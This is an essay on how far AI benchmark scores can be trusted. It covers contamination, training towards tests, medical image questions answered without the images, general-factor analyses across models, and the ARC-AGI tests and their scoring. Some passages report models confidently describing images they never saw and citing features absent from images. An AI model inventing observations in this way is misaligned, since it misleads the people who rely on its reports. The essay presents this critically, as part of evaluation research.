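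Of the articles reviewed, 46.6% offered no evidence of validity. The other 53.4% included articles whose authors only suggested that their design better captured what users want. Only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Random sampling played some part in 17.1% of benchmarks and was the only sampling method in 7.0%. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk of non-random sampling with AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems many benchmarks reuse. Because the competition bans calculators, its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on AIME is a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers.

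These percentages are less certain than they appear, because two reviewers who read the same article agreed moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also left out tests that companies publish without going through a conference, including some of the most influential ones.

A benchmark can be valid even if its makers never demonstrated its validity, so Branford and Kraft (2026) go too far in *The Benchmark Trap* when they conclude from the review that the missing evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as their worked example. It has no held-out questions and its makers published no analysis of errors, but Bean and colleagues still judge it a generally valid measure of school mathematics. They are doubtful about treating a GSM8K score as a measure of logical reasoning.

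### Contamination and training towards the test

Even a well-designed test loses validity if models have seen the questions. Suppose a model can solve 60% of items it has never met. Thirty percent of the test has leaked into its training data, and it answers all of the leaked items correctly:

- leaked items: 0.30 × 100% = 30%
- unseen items: 0.70 × 60% = 42%
- reported score: 30% + 42% = 72%

Suppose 30% of a benchmark's items have leaked into a model's training data, and the model answers all of those correctly but only 60% of the unseen ones. It scores 72%, which ranks it above a model with no leaked items that solves 70%, even though the second model is ten points better on unseen items. If c is the leaked share and p is the success rate on unseen items, the score is c + (1 − c)p and the inflation is c(1 − p). The inflation shrinks as models improve, so with the same leak, a model that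 solves 95% of unseen items gains only 1.5 points. Only a large leak can explain a score near the ceiling. If 90% of the items have leaked, for example, a model that solves 70% of unseen items scores 97%.

Outsiders rarely know what c is. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) cites an October 2024 survey of 30 prominent language models, in which the developers of only nine had reported how far their training data overlapped with test data. Outsiders can still look for signs of overlap by comparing a model's results on old and new questions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor did this with GPT-4, using problems from the programming site Codeforces. It regularly solved easy problems that had appeared before September 5, 2021, but none of the later ones they tried. Few results are this stark, and GPT-4 is an old model, but the method works for any model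 with a known training cut-off.

Even if no test items have leaked, a developer can train a model towards a test by writing or selecting practice material that closely resembles the items. Observers suspect developers have done this for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. The model does get better at items of that kind, but the score overstates its skill at everything else the benchmark's name implies. Bean and colleagues point out that this can happen without bad faith, because researchers keep the methods that raise scores on popular benchmarks and drop the others.

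Other cases look worse. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for Meta's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks, which is an admission of manipulation. They also criticise OpenAI for secretly funding the FrontierMath problems, with only a verbal promise not to train on them. This arrangement gave OpenAI an opportunity to cheat, which is reason enough for distrust, but it does not show that OpenAI cheated.

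### Medical questions without the pictures

Experimenters can find out what a score measures by changing something that should affect it, or something that should not, and checking whether the score changes. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Readiness* with medical questions that pair a short case description with one or more images, such as X-rays or photographs of skin. They tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two multiple-choice sets named after the journals NEJM and JAMA.

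In the first test, which removed the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the 743 NEJM questions but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the 1,141 JAMA questions. The small drop on JAMA mainly reflects the benchmark's questions. If the case description gives the answer away, a model can reasonably use it, but the score then has little to do with reading images. In a separate assessment, clinicians also rated JAMA as mostly solvable from text.

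The next tests used 175 NEJM questions that the clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. Each had five options, so random guessing would score 20%. Gu and colleagues shuffled the options, then replaced the wrong ones with irrelevant answers from other questions. In the last test, they swapped the image in 40 questions for one that made a different option correct.

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
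|---|---|---|---|
| **175 questions that need the image** | | | |
| Image and text | 66.3 | 67.4 | 61.7 |
| Image and text, options shuffled | 70.9 | 70.3 | 64.0 |
| Text only | 37.7 | 37.1 | 37.7 |
| Text only, options shuffled | 32.0 | 33.1 | 31.4 |
| Text only, all four wrong options replaced | 20.0 | 17.1 | 20.0 |
| **40 questions for the image swap** | | | |
| Original image | 83.3 | 80.8 | 76.7 |
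| Swapped image | 51.7 | 47.5 | 52.5 |

The text-only results cast the most doubt on the scores. Without the image, these questions are often little more than "What is the diagnosis?", yet the models scored nearly twice what guessing would give. The advantage disappeared when Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options, so it must have come from the particular set of options. The models may have memorised the questions, or learned which diagnosis tends to be right when it is listed with those others. GPT-4o, an older model, got the lowest score, 3.4%, because it mostly declined to answer, although a doctor would prefer that response.

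The shuffling test provides much weaker evidence. With 175 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so GPT-5's fall of 5.7 points could be due to chance. When the image was present, its score rose by nearly as much after shuffling.

GPT-5 got half of the questions right after the image swap, which suggests that it used the images unreliably. A model that ignored the new images would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero. Gu and colleagues instead read the result as evidence that models match familiar pictures to familiar answers, though they acknowledge that some of the new images may also have been harder to read.

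Some of the models' correct answers came with explanations that described features not in the image. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy for most models.

The next generation of models had the same weakness. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images and without saying that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. That ratio overstates what they could answer without the images, because it includes lucky guesses. But in a separate test that also asked about absent images, current models from all three companies confidently described what they could not have seen more than 60% of the time on average. They did worse in this respect than the GPT-4o that Gu and colleagues had tested.

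Wording also affects performance, though less predictably. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that emotional language in medical cases cut GPT-5's performance by 39% on the study's own index and raised Gemini 3 Pro's by about as much. These experiments predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so it remains open whether the newest models still have this problem.

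### Whether conclusions from several tests combine

A natural response is to rely on several tests, each sound for its own purpose. Reynolds argues that this may not be enough, because conclusions that are each justified need not add up to a justified combination. The argument starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", a made-up word for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, but they disagree about the next emerald. Goodman called a description "projectible" if we may extend it from observed cases to new ones. Reynolds applies the term to the extension itself, and states the problem for chains of such extensions as follows:

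Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) do not imply Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here C₁ and C₂ are inferences, Warr means that the evidence justifies an inference, and C₂ ∘ C₁ is the inference made by applying C₁ and then C₂.

Separate findings about a system may leave a necessary step untested. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the tester supplies the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool built on that model. These findings do not establish that the reviewed memos are sound, because neither study checked whether the tool finds the right cases. If it misses a decisive case in 20% of requests and the lawyers do not search for omissions, a fifth of the memos are defective even though both findings are true. In a similar real case, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases,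 but Magesh and colleagues later measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

Combining two accurate studies can give a wrong prediction about which system will have fewer defects left after review. Suppose one study has two systems produce 100 drafts each. System A, which has a high benchmark score, produces 10 drafts with one defect each, and system B, which has a low score, produces 40. A second study finds that reviewers catch 45 of these 50 defects, or 90%. Applying that rate to both systems predicts one remaining defect for A and four for B. But if A's defects are omissions, which reviewers miss half the time, and B's are invented citations, which they always catch, A is left with five defects and B with none.

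Success in law, mathematics, coding and spatial puzzles could equally mean that a model is generally capable or that it does well on short, self-contained problems in familiar formats. Adding a fifth subject in the same style cannot show which explanation is right, but changing the style might.

This argument places the burden of proof on people who infer general intelligence from scores, but it is not evidence that models lack general intelligence. Taken too far, it would undermine all learning from experience, since any two situations differ in some way. To avoid this, Reynolds asks critics to name differences that could plausibly change the result, such as live search in place of supplied texts. He also allows a chain to grow as researchers test each connection in it.

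### What imperfect tests can still do

One good defence of benchmarks is that private and freshly written tests deal well with memorised answers. Humanity's Last Exam held some questions back, and Roig's company, Kamiwaza AI, generates new items by filling 19 templates with random values and files, so that no model should be given the same item twice.

Private test questions offer less protection against shortcuts. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The held-out questions were new to the model but followed the same patterns as the public ones. This may be one reason Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that keeping test data private slows saturation.

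The other reply is that a flawed test can still have predictive value. By the formula above, contamination that affects all models equally inflates every score but leaves the ranking unchanged. Despite their criticism, Gu and colleagues found that newer models did better even under their stricter conditions, and took this as a sign of real progress. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored higher than o4-mini and GPT-4o on the full NEJM set, on the 175 questions that need the image, and after the image swap. All three sets of questions come from NEJM, which makes the agreement less impressive. On Roig's office-style tasks, newer Llama and Qwen models did not always beat their predecessors, contrary to the usual benchmark rankings, though Roig has a product to promote.

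People who rely on a benchmark score have to check, for each use, whether it predicts anything useful, including in paid work. Reynolds accepts that a score can predict a specific outcome even if it does not measure any single ability. That is enough for a buyer who wants to know which of two models will make fewer mistakes on a known kind of task. A claim of general intelligence is also a prediction, but about tasks that nobody has listed. A good record on known tasks supports that claim only as far as the new tasks resemble them.

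## Whether scores on many benchmarks reveal one general ability

Language models that do well at one kind of task usually do well at others, which makes a good record on known tasks better evidence about untested ones. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they have in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. People's scores on mental tests show a similar pattern, which many psychologists take as evidence of general intelligence.

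### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on quite different ones. He proposed that a single quantity, which he called g, contributed to all the scores. In modern terms, g is a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across tests. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, report that human mental tests have an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 and that the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation.

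Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, summarises why psychologists take g seriously. It appears in many populations and predicts educational attainment and job performance. Estimates of g from independently constructed test sets correlate at more than 0.95, so g depends little on which tests a psychologist picks.

A general factor describes differences between test-takers, not how able they are. It appears among people at every level of ability, and Ilić and Gignac note that researchers have found one in dogs, orangutans and deer. A general factor among language models would show that some models are better than others on nearly all benchmarks, but it could not show that any of them had reached a human level.

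### How factor analysis extracts a factor

Suppose many people take three tests, and each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7. The analyst first rescales the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which makes the total variance 3. The next step is to find the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Since the tests are interchangeable here, the weights are equal, at 1/√3 each. The variance of the sum is then:

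(1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.7)/3 = 7.2/3 = 2.4

The three ones are the variances of the tests, and each of the three correlations counts twice. The result, 2.4, is the first eigenvalue of the table of correlations, and it accounts for 2.4/3 = 80% of the total variance. The other two eigenvalues are 0.3 each, so each accounts for 10%. If the tests were unrelated, all three eigenvalues would be 1, and each would account for only a third of the variance.

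This method is called principal component analysis. Factor analysis in the strict sense also allows each test to have some variance of its own:

score = loading × factor + remainder

To reproduce correlations of 0.7, each loading must be √0.7, or about 0.84. The factor then explains 70% of the variance of each test, and all of the variance that the tests share. The same data can therefore give 80%, 70% or 100%, depending on the method and on whether the percentage is of the total variance or only the shared variance, so figures from different studies are often not comparable.

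Random numbers also produce a largest eigenvalue, which tends to be larger in small samples. Analysts therefore often use parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data of the same size would usually produce.

Saturated benchmarks provide almost no evidence about whether models have one general ability. If all the leading models score 98% or 99%, there is hardly any variation to correlate with their scores on other benchmarks. The evidence for a general factor comes from tests on which models still differ.

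### One dominant factor across language models

Ilić and Gignac collected results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and their test scores, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. All 66 correlations among their 12 tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, well above the usual figure for humans.

The difference from humans is partly due to low noise in the scores, because models do not get tired or distracted and many of the tests had hundreds of questions. On the six shortest tests, the mean correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also rather similar. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and the three knowledge tests among them correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning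 knowledge and skill acquired in training.

Krakauer asked whether the factor changes over time. His data cover 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores are missing. He therefore based the main analysis on the 19 models with scores on all five of these benchmarks: MMLU, the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH, the coding test HumanEval and the science test GPQA Diamond. The first principal component explained 90% of the variance. This figure is inflated because newer models tend to be better at everything, and it dropped to 77% when Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's trend over time.

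The "fall" in the paper's title is the first component's decline from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among models from the following six months. Krakauer attributes it to developers specialising. But each group has only seven models, and with so few, random numbers would give a first component above 58% one time in 20. The second period was also shorter and its models scored closer to the ceiling, both of which tend to weaken correlations. Krakauer acknowledges that an apparent further decline after September 2024 rests on only four models, too few to test.

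Krakauer also argues that models trade one ability off against another, citing the mostly negative correlations (mean −0.24) left after removing the general factor. But arithmetic largely explains these negative correlations. When five tests have nearly equal weights in the first component, removing it leaves remainders that add up to about zero for each model. The correlations between those remainders must then average about −1/4, whatever the models are like.

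*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used more recent data and fixed its hypotheses in advance. The data are a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, with 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning that they imitate paid work or the use of software tools.

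The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a possible 12, or 79% of the variance. The second was 0.91, well below the 1.57 needed to pass parallel analysis, so Zhu retained one factor. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share, and 59.6% after Zhu adjusted for release date. The size of that drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

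Together, these studies are good evidence that one dimension dominates the differences between models, but much weaker evidence about whether its dominance is growing or shrinking.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turns the single dimension into a measuring scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, its Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks. A plain average would be unfair, because models have taken different tests and some tests are harder. The index instead assumes that the scores follow an S-shaped curve, given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*:

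expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, the number that the index reports.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model with C = D should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level.

A statistical program estimates all of these numbers together. If the same models score 80% on one test and 30% on another, the second test must be harder, so the program can compare a model that took only the first test with one that took only the second. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

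Two benchmarks in Epoch AI's data, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. The expected scores for a model at 150 are:

- ARC-AGI: 1/(1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) = 72%
- WeirdML: 1/(1 + e^(−0.08 × 4.6)) = 59%

The index assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the method, write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that this is "of course not the case" and that they made the assumption for simplicity. The index would give each model a single number even if the model's abilities were unrelated, so the index alone is not evidence of a general ability. How well the curve fits is better evidence. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

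The spacing of the scale is also an assumption. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the scale to IQ and points out that a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 85 to 100. A straight line on a chart of the index may therefore reflect the formula as much as AI progress.

### Predicting scores on other tests

A general factor summarises known scores and also helps to predict scores that the analyst has not seen. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, compiled the public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of the scores and estimated them from the rest. Their best method described each model with just two numbers, and half of its estimates were within 4.6 points of the true score. For 27 models released later than the predictor's training data, five known scores per model were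 enough to predict the others with a median error of 4.83 points. Changing the evaluation harness alone can move a score by more than five points, so this is about as accurate as anyone could expect.

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) predicted models' results on 112 tasks from the models' answers to only 16 questions from other tasks. The average error was below 7 percentage points. Their method used a general factor plus several narrower abilities, and it did better than a version with one ability.

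Benchmark scores also predict some measures outside the usual exams. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score explained 85% of the variation in models' time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), measured by the evaluator METR. A time horizon is the length of task, based on how long skilled humans take, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In Zhu's study, a simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in scores on the economic benchmarks. Using three factors raised this to 81%, but the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods.

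These impressive results are the best reason to think that a common factor is more than a statistical curiosity. But in the studies by Zeng and Papailiopoulos and by Krumdick and colleagues, other models had already taken the "unseen" tests, so the analysts knew roughly how hard they were. For a task that no model has tried, analysts could use the factor to estimate which models will do best, but not whether any of them will succeed.

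### Bigger and newer models

Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, scores on different benchmarks might correlate because models with more parameters (the values that training sets) or more training computation score higher on many of them.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested whether scores on 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard reflect one general ability. One factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and it looked to Kearns like a proxy for model size. Adjusting for the number of parameters lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the correlation, but not most of it.

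Kearns also reports that a model of the data that includes size replaces the dominant factor with two of similar importance. But that model also rescaled the scores to fit an S-shaped curve. A version with the rescaling but without size gave almost the same factors, so the rescaling probably accounts for the change. Ilić and Gignac's data also suggest that size explains only part of the general factor. The factor had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters, which accounts for 29% of its variance.

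Training compute is harder to rule out because developers often keep it secret. Zhu had compute figures for 58 models. He found that adjusting for both compute and release date weakened the first factor no more than adjusting for release date alone.

The shoe-size comparison is also flawed, because more training makes models better at tests, whereas bigger feet do not increase a child's vocabulary. If the same training improves mathematics, coding and reading together, that is itself a kind of generality.

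### Training for the same tests

Developers want good results on the same well-known benchmarks, so they may be improving many separate abilities at once. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham describes two possible worlds, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of that work because customers want all the abilities.

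Burnham finds a little evidence for the contingent world. In Epoch AI's data, the first component explained about half of the variance. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, separated models that were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The top five models on this component were all Claude models, so Burnham calls it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics.

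Successful prediction only partly answers the objection. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted new models' scores on tests that were already public, so developers could have prepared for all of them. The result for time horizons is somewhat better evidence, because older models could not have been trained for a measure that did not yet exist. However, it compares models with a wide range of release dates, which Epoch AI warns raises correlations between almost any two benchmarks.

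Burnham suggests finding an uncontaminated test of some unusual ability and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders do not know what is unusual for a model, since they have not seen its training data. If the general factor is contingent on what developers train for, they could keep raising scores on those tasks, but their models would improve little on the unfamiliar tasks that general intelligence is supposed to cover.

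### A factor across models and a mechanism inside one

Factor analysis compares scores across models and does not examine how any model works internally. Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric g", the statistical pattern, from "psychological g", a real capacity that causes it. The pattern can exist without the capacity. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests may correlate simply because they draw on overlapping sets of small abilities.

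Tests that draw on overlapping abilities can produce a common factor even when no general ability exists, as the earlier example shows. Suppose there is a very large pool of unrelated, equally important abilities, and each of three tests draws on a random 70% of them. Any two tests then share 70% of their abilities, which gives a correlation of 0.7 and a first eigenvalue of 2.4, so one factor accounts for 80% of the variance. Benchmarks for language models could overlap like this, since most of them require a model to read instructions, keep track of details and produce an answer in the right form.

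One reply is Reynolds's point that a score can predict an outcome without measuring any single ability. A fourth test that drew on 70% of the same pool would also correlate with the others at 0.7. If general intelligence is defined by performance, such prediction may be all that matters. Krakauer adds that the factor appears even among models released within months of each other, which he considers the strongest evidence against a purely statistical explanation. This suggests that a time trend doesn't fully explain the factor, but Thomson's overlapping abilities would produce the same result.

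### Abilities that nobody tested

Ilić and Gignac avoided calling their factor "artificial general intelligence" partly because none of their 12 tests measured spatial ability. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) uses the term "dimension gap" for abilities that a set of benchmarks misses, either because no benchmark tests them or because models differ too little in them for the difference to show.

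GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' framework. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores have no variance and the test drops out of the analysis. A general factor could therefore explain 90% of the differences among models even if none of them could store long-term memories.

A narrow set of tests can also make one factor look more general than it is. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. The paper treats this as evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing, and it proposes more basic cognitive tests to cover what they miss. Other studies have found two or three factors. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes this disagreement mainly to changes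 in the models studied and to benchmarks that lack coverage and diversity.

The best reply is to add different kinds of tests and check whether the factor still appears. Zhu's economic benchmarks are a fair test because they require many steps and tool use, whereas most exams require a single answer. They correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another, which is good evidence that the factor extends beyond exams. The evidence does not yet cover every kind of task, since even the 133 benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected are concentrated in mathematics, coding, tool use and knowledge.

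## The ARC-AGI tests, built to resist memorisation

The ARC-AGI series is the best-known attempt to test AI systems on unfamiliar tasks. François Chollet published the first version in 2019, alongside his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded with Mike Knoop, released the second in March 2025 and the third in March 2026. All three were meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, and AI systems now score near the ceiling on each. People who doubt that saturation means much usually object that the machine has seen the answers before. Chollet designed the tests to rule that out, so these results are the hardest for them to dismiss.

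### A puzzle from the first version

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each at most 30 by 30 cells. A hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce its partner. A simple puzzle in this format could run as follows:

1. In the first pair, a black grid contains two green outlines. The large one on the left is a closed loop, and the small one on the right has a gap. The second grid is the same, except that the inside of the closed loop has turned yellow.
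2. The solver might guess that the rule is "fill closed loops". But "fill the larger outline" and "fill the outline on the left" fit just as well.
3. In the second pair, the large outline on the left has the gap and the small one on the right is closed. Only the small one turns yellow, which rules out both alternatives.
4. The test grid has five outlines of various shapes, two of them closed. The solver fills those two and copies everything else.

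Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old puzzles is little help, and a handful of examples is too few for a system to learn the rule statistically. The rules rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object and basic geometry. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people took about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but required several steps of reasoning, and people took about five minutes.

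### From 5% to saturation, twice

Language models' scores on the first version rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet's post for ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The post announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. o3 was an early reasoning model, which worked through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles, but Chollet still called the result a surprising step up in the ability to adapt to new tasks. The version OpenAI later released was not the one ARC Prize had tested.

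Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-2. In spring 2025, eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* listed scores of 0.0% for Claude 3.7 and 1.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, and ARC Prize (2025) had verified a score of 54% for Gemini 3 Pro, run with extra software that made it check and revise its answers. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

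Both versions are now saturated in the strict sense. Ten entries in that table tie at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index is exactly 1. On ARC-AGI-2, the first and fifth entries are two percentage points apart, which gives an index of 0.96 for a test of 120 puzzles.

### How models could prepare for unseen puzzles

ARC Prize kept its official test puzzles private, so models could not have memorised them. But the private puzzles resembled the public ones, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could exploit that. A model generates new puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the generated puzzles cover the space of likely puzzles so densely that a test puzzle closely resembles ones the model has already trained on.

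ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, though it could not tell whether developers had done it on purpose or how much it had raised the scores. Its main evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. This is the correct ARC colour code, but the model had received the grids as tables of numbers, and the testers had mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. This is good evidence that the training data contained plenty of ARC material, but much weaker evidence that the material produced the score, since a model could learn the colour code from a few web pages.

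A second weakness is that some systems with no claim to generality do fairly well on the tests. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) acknowledges that a brute-force search through possible rules could have scored 49% on the first version as early as 2020. A network with 7 million parameters, far smaller than any leading language model, later scored 45% on the same version.

More recently, contestants have built strong systems specifically for these tests. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest in December 2026 with a system that ran offline and scored 91.25% on the private puzzles. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with a compressed open model running on four modest processors. Frieder credits the result to many complementary engineering choices rather than any single one. A high score can therefore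 reflect much human ingenuity aimed at one kind of puzzle.

### An environment from the third version

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with small games without instructions, called "environments". It has 135 of them, of which ARC Prize published only 25. ARC Prize made the private ones harder and gave them different mechanics, so that practice on the public games would help less. The designers also checked for environments that were too alike, and counted two as too alike if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined.

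The environment with the code name tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player meets it like this:

1. The screen shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player knows which actions are available, from a set of at most five keys, an undo command and a click on a chosen cell. A model is told that it is playing a game and should win. Nobody explains which cells are the player, the walls or the exit.
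2. The player tries an action and sees what changes. The first level is easy on purpose, so that a few moves reveal how the controls work.
3. Guards and patrols add rules that the player has to discover by running into them. A plan that works in an empty maze can fail once something in it moves.
4. Finishing a level opens the next one. There are nine, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

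ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra handled tu93 when it could write and run its own code. It first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added one for the rules of combat, one to model the patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened. This looks much like what people mean by working something out. ARC Prize points out that the run shows what the model and its tools can do together, and that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

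### Scoring by the number of actions

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. Reasoning does not count, however long it takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a, then:

level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 115%

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and a level it does not finish scores zero. Later levels weigh more. In an environment with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. Suppose an AI completes three of the five, matching the baseline on the first and third but taking twice as many actions on the second:

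(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1)/15 = 4.5/15 = 30%

ARC Prize also caps an environment's score at the weighted share of levels completed, here 6/15 or 40%, so an AI cannot make up for unfinished levels by finishing the easy ones quickly.

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Under the formula, an AI that finished only the first level of every five-level environment, taking five times as many actions as a human, would score 0.04/15, or about 0.3%. The leading models of March 2026 were therefore hardly getting past the tutorials.

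### What the human baseline represents

To set the baseline, ARC Prize paid about 500 members of the public to play in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. Around ten people tried each environment once, without instructions. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. ARC Prize used the second-best player's count until April 2026, when it switched to the median because one lucky early choice could decide the result. The switch raised scores by only about half a point.

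ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the starting position as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." These two numbers measure different things. The human figure means that at least two people had beaten each environment. In the results that ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists for the 25 public environments, 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended with every level solved. Time limits of 20 to 30 minutes may explain some of the failures. Still, a typical participant would have scored far below 100%, and the median leaves out everyone who got stuck. An AI that scores 100% has done better than nearly any individual in the study could expect to.

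The models caught up within six months of the launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 was still at 0.43% in May. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September, and GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November. In one of its near-perfect runs, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level.

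ARC Prize admits it expected that even an AI able to solve the games would need much more trial and error than a person. Instead, the leading models tend either to fail to understand a game at all or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people do.

People are still much cheaper than Astra. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 environments, or about $340 each, while human testers received about $13 per environment attempted, plus small bonuses for success. AI running costs tend to fall quickly, so the price gap seems a poor basis for a lasting distinction.

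### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

Astra got two very different scores on the same private environments because ARC Prize ran it in two harnesses. The standard harness keeps the model's visible notes from one turn to the next but not the hidden reasoning behind them, so the model has to choose at each turn what to write down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features of OpenAI's interface that keep the hidden reasoning between turns and condense the history when it gets too long.

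| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

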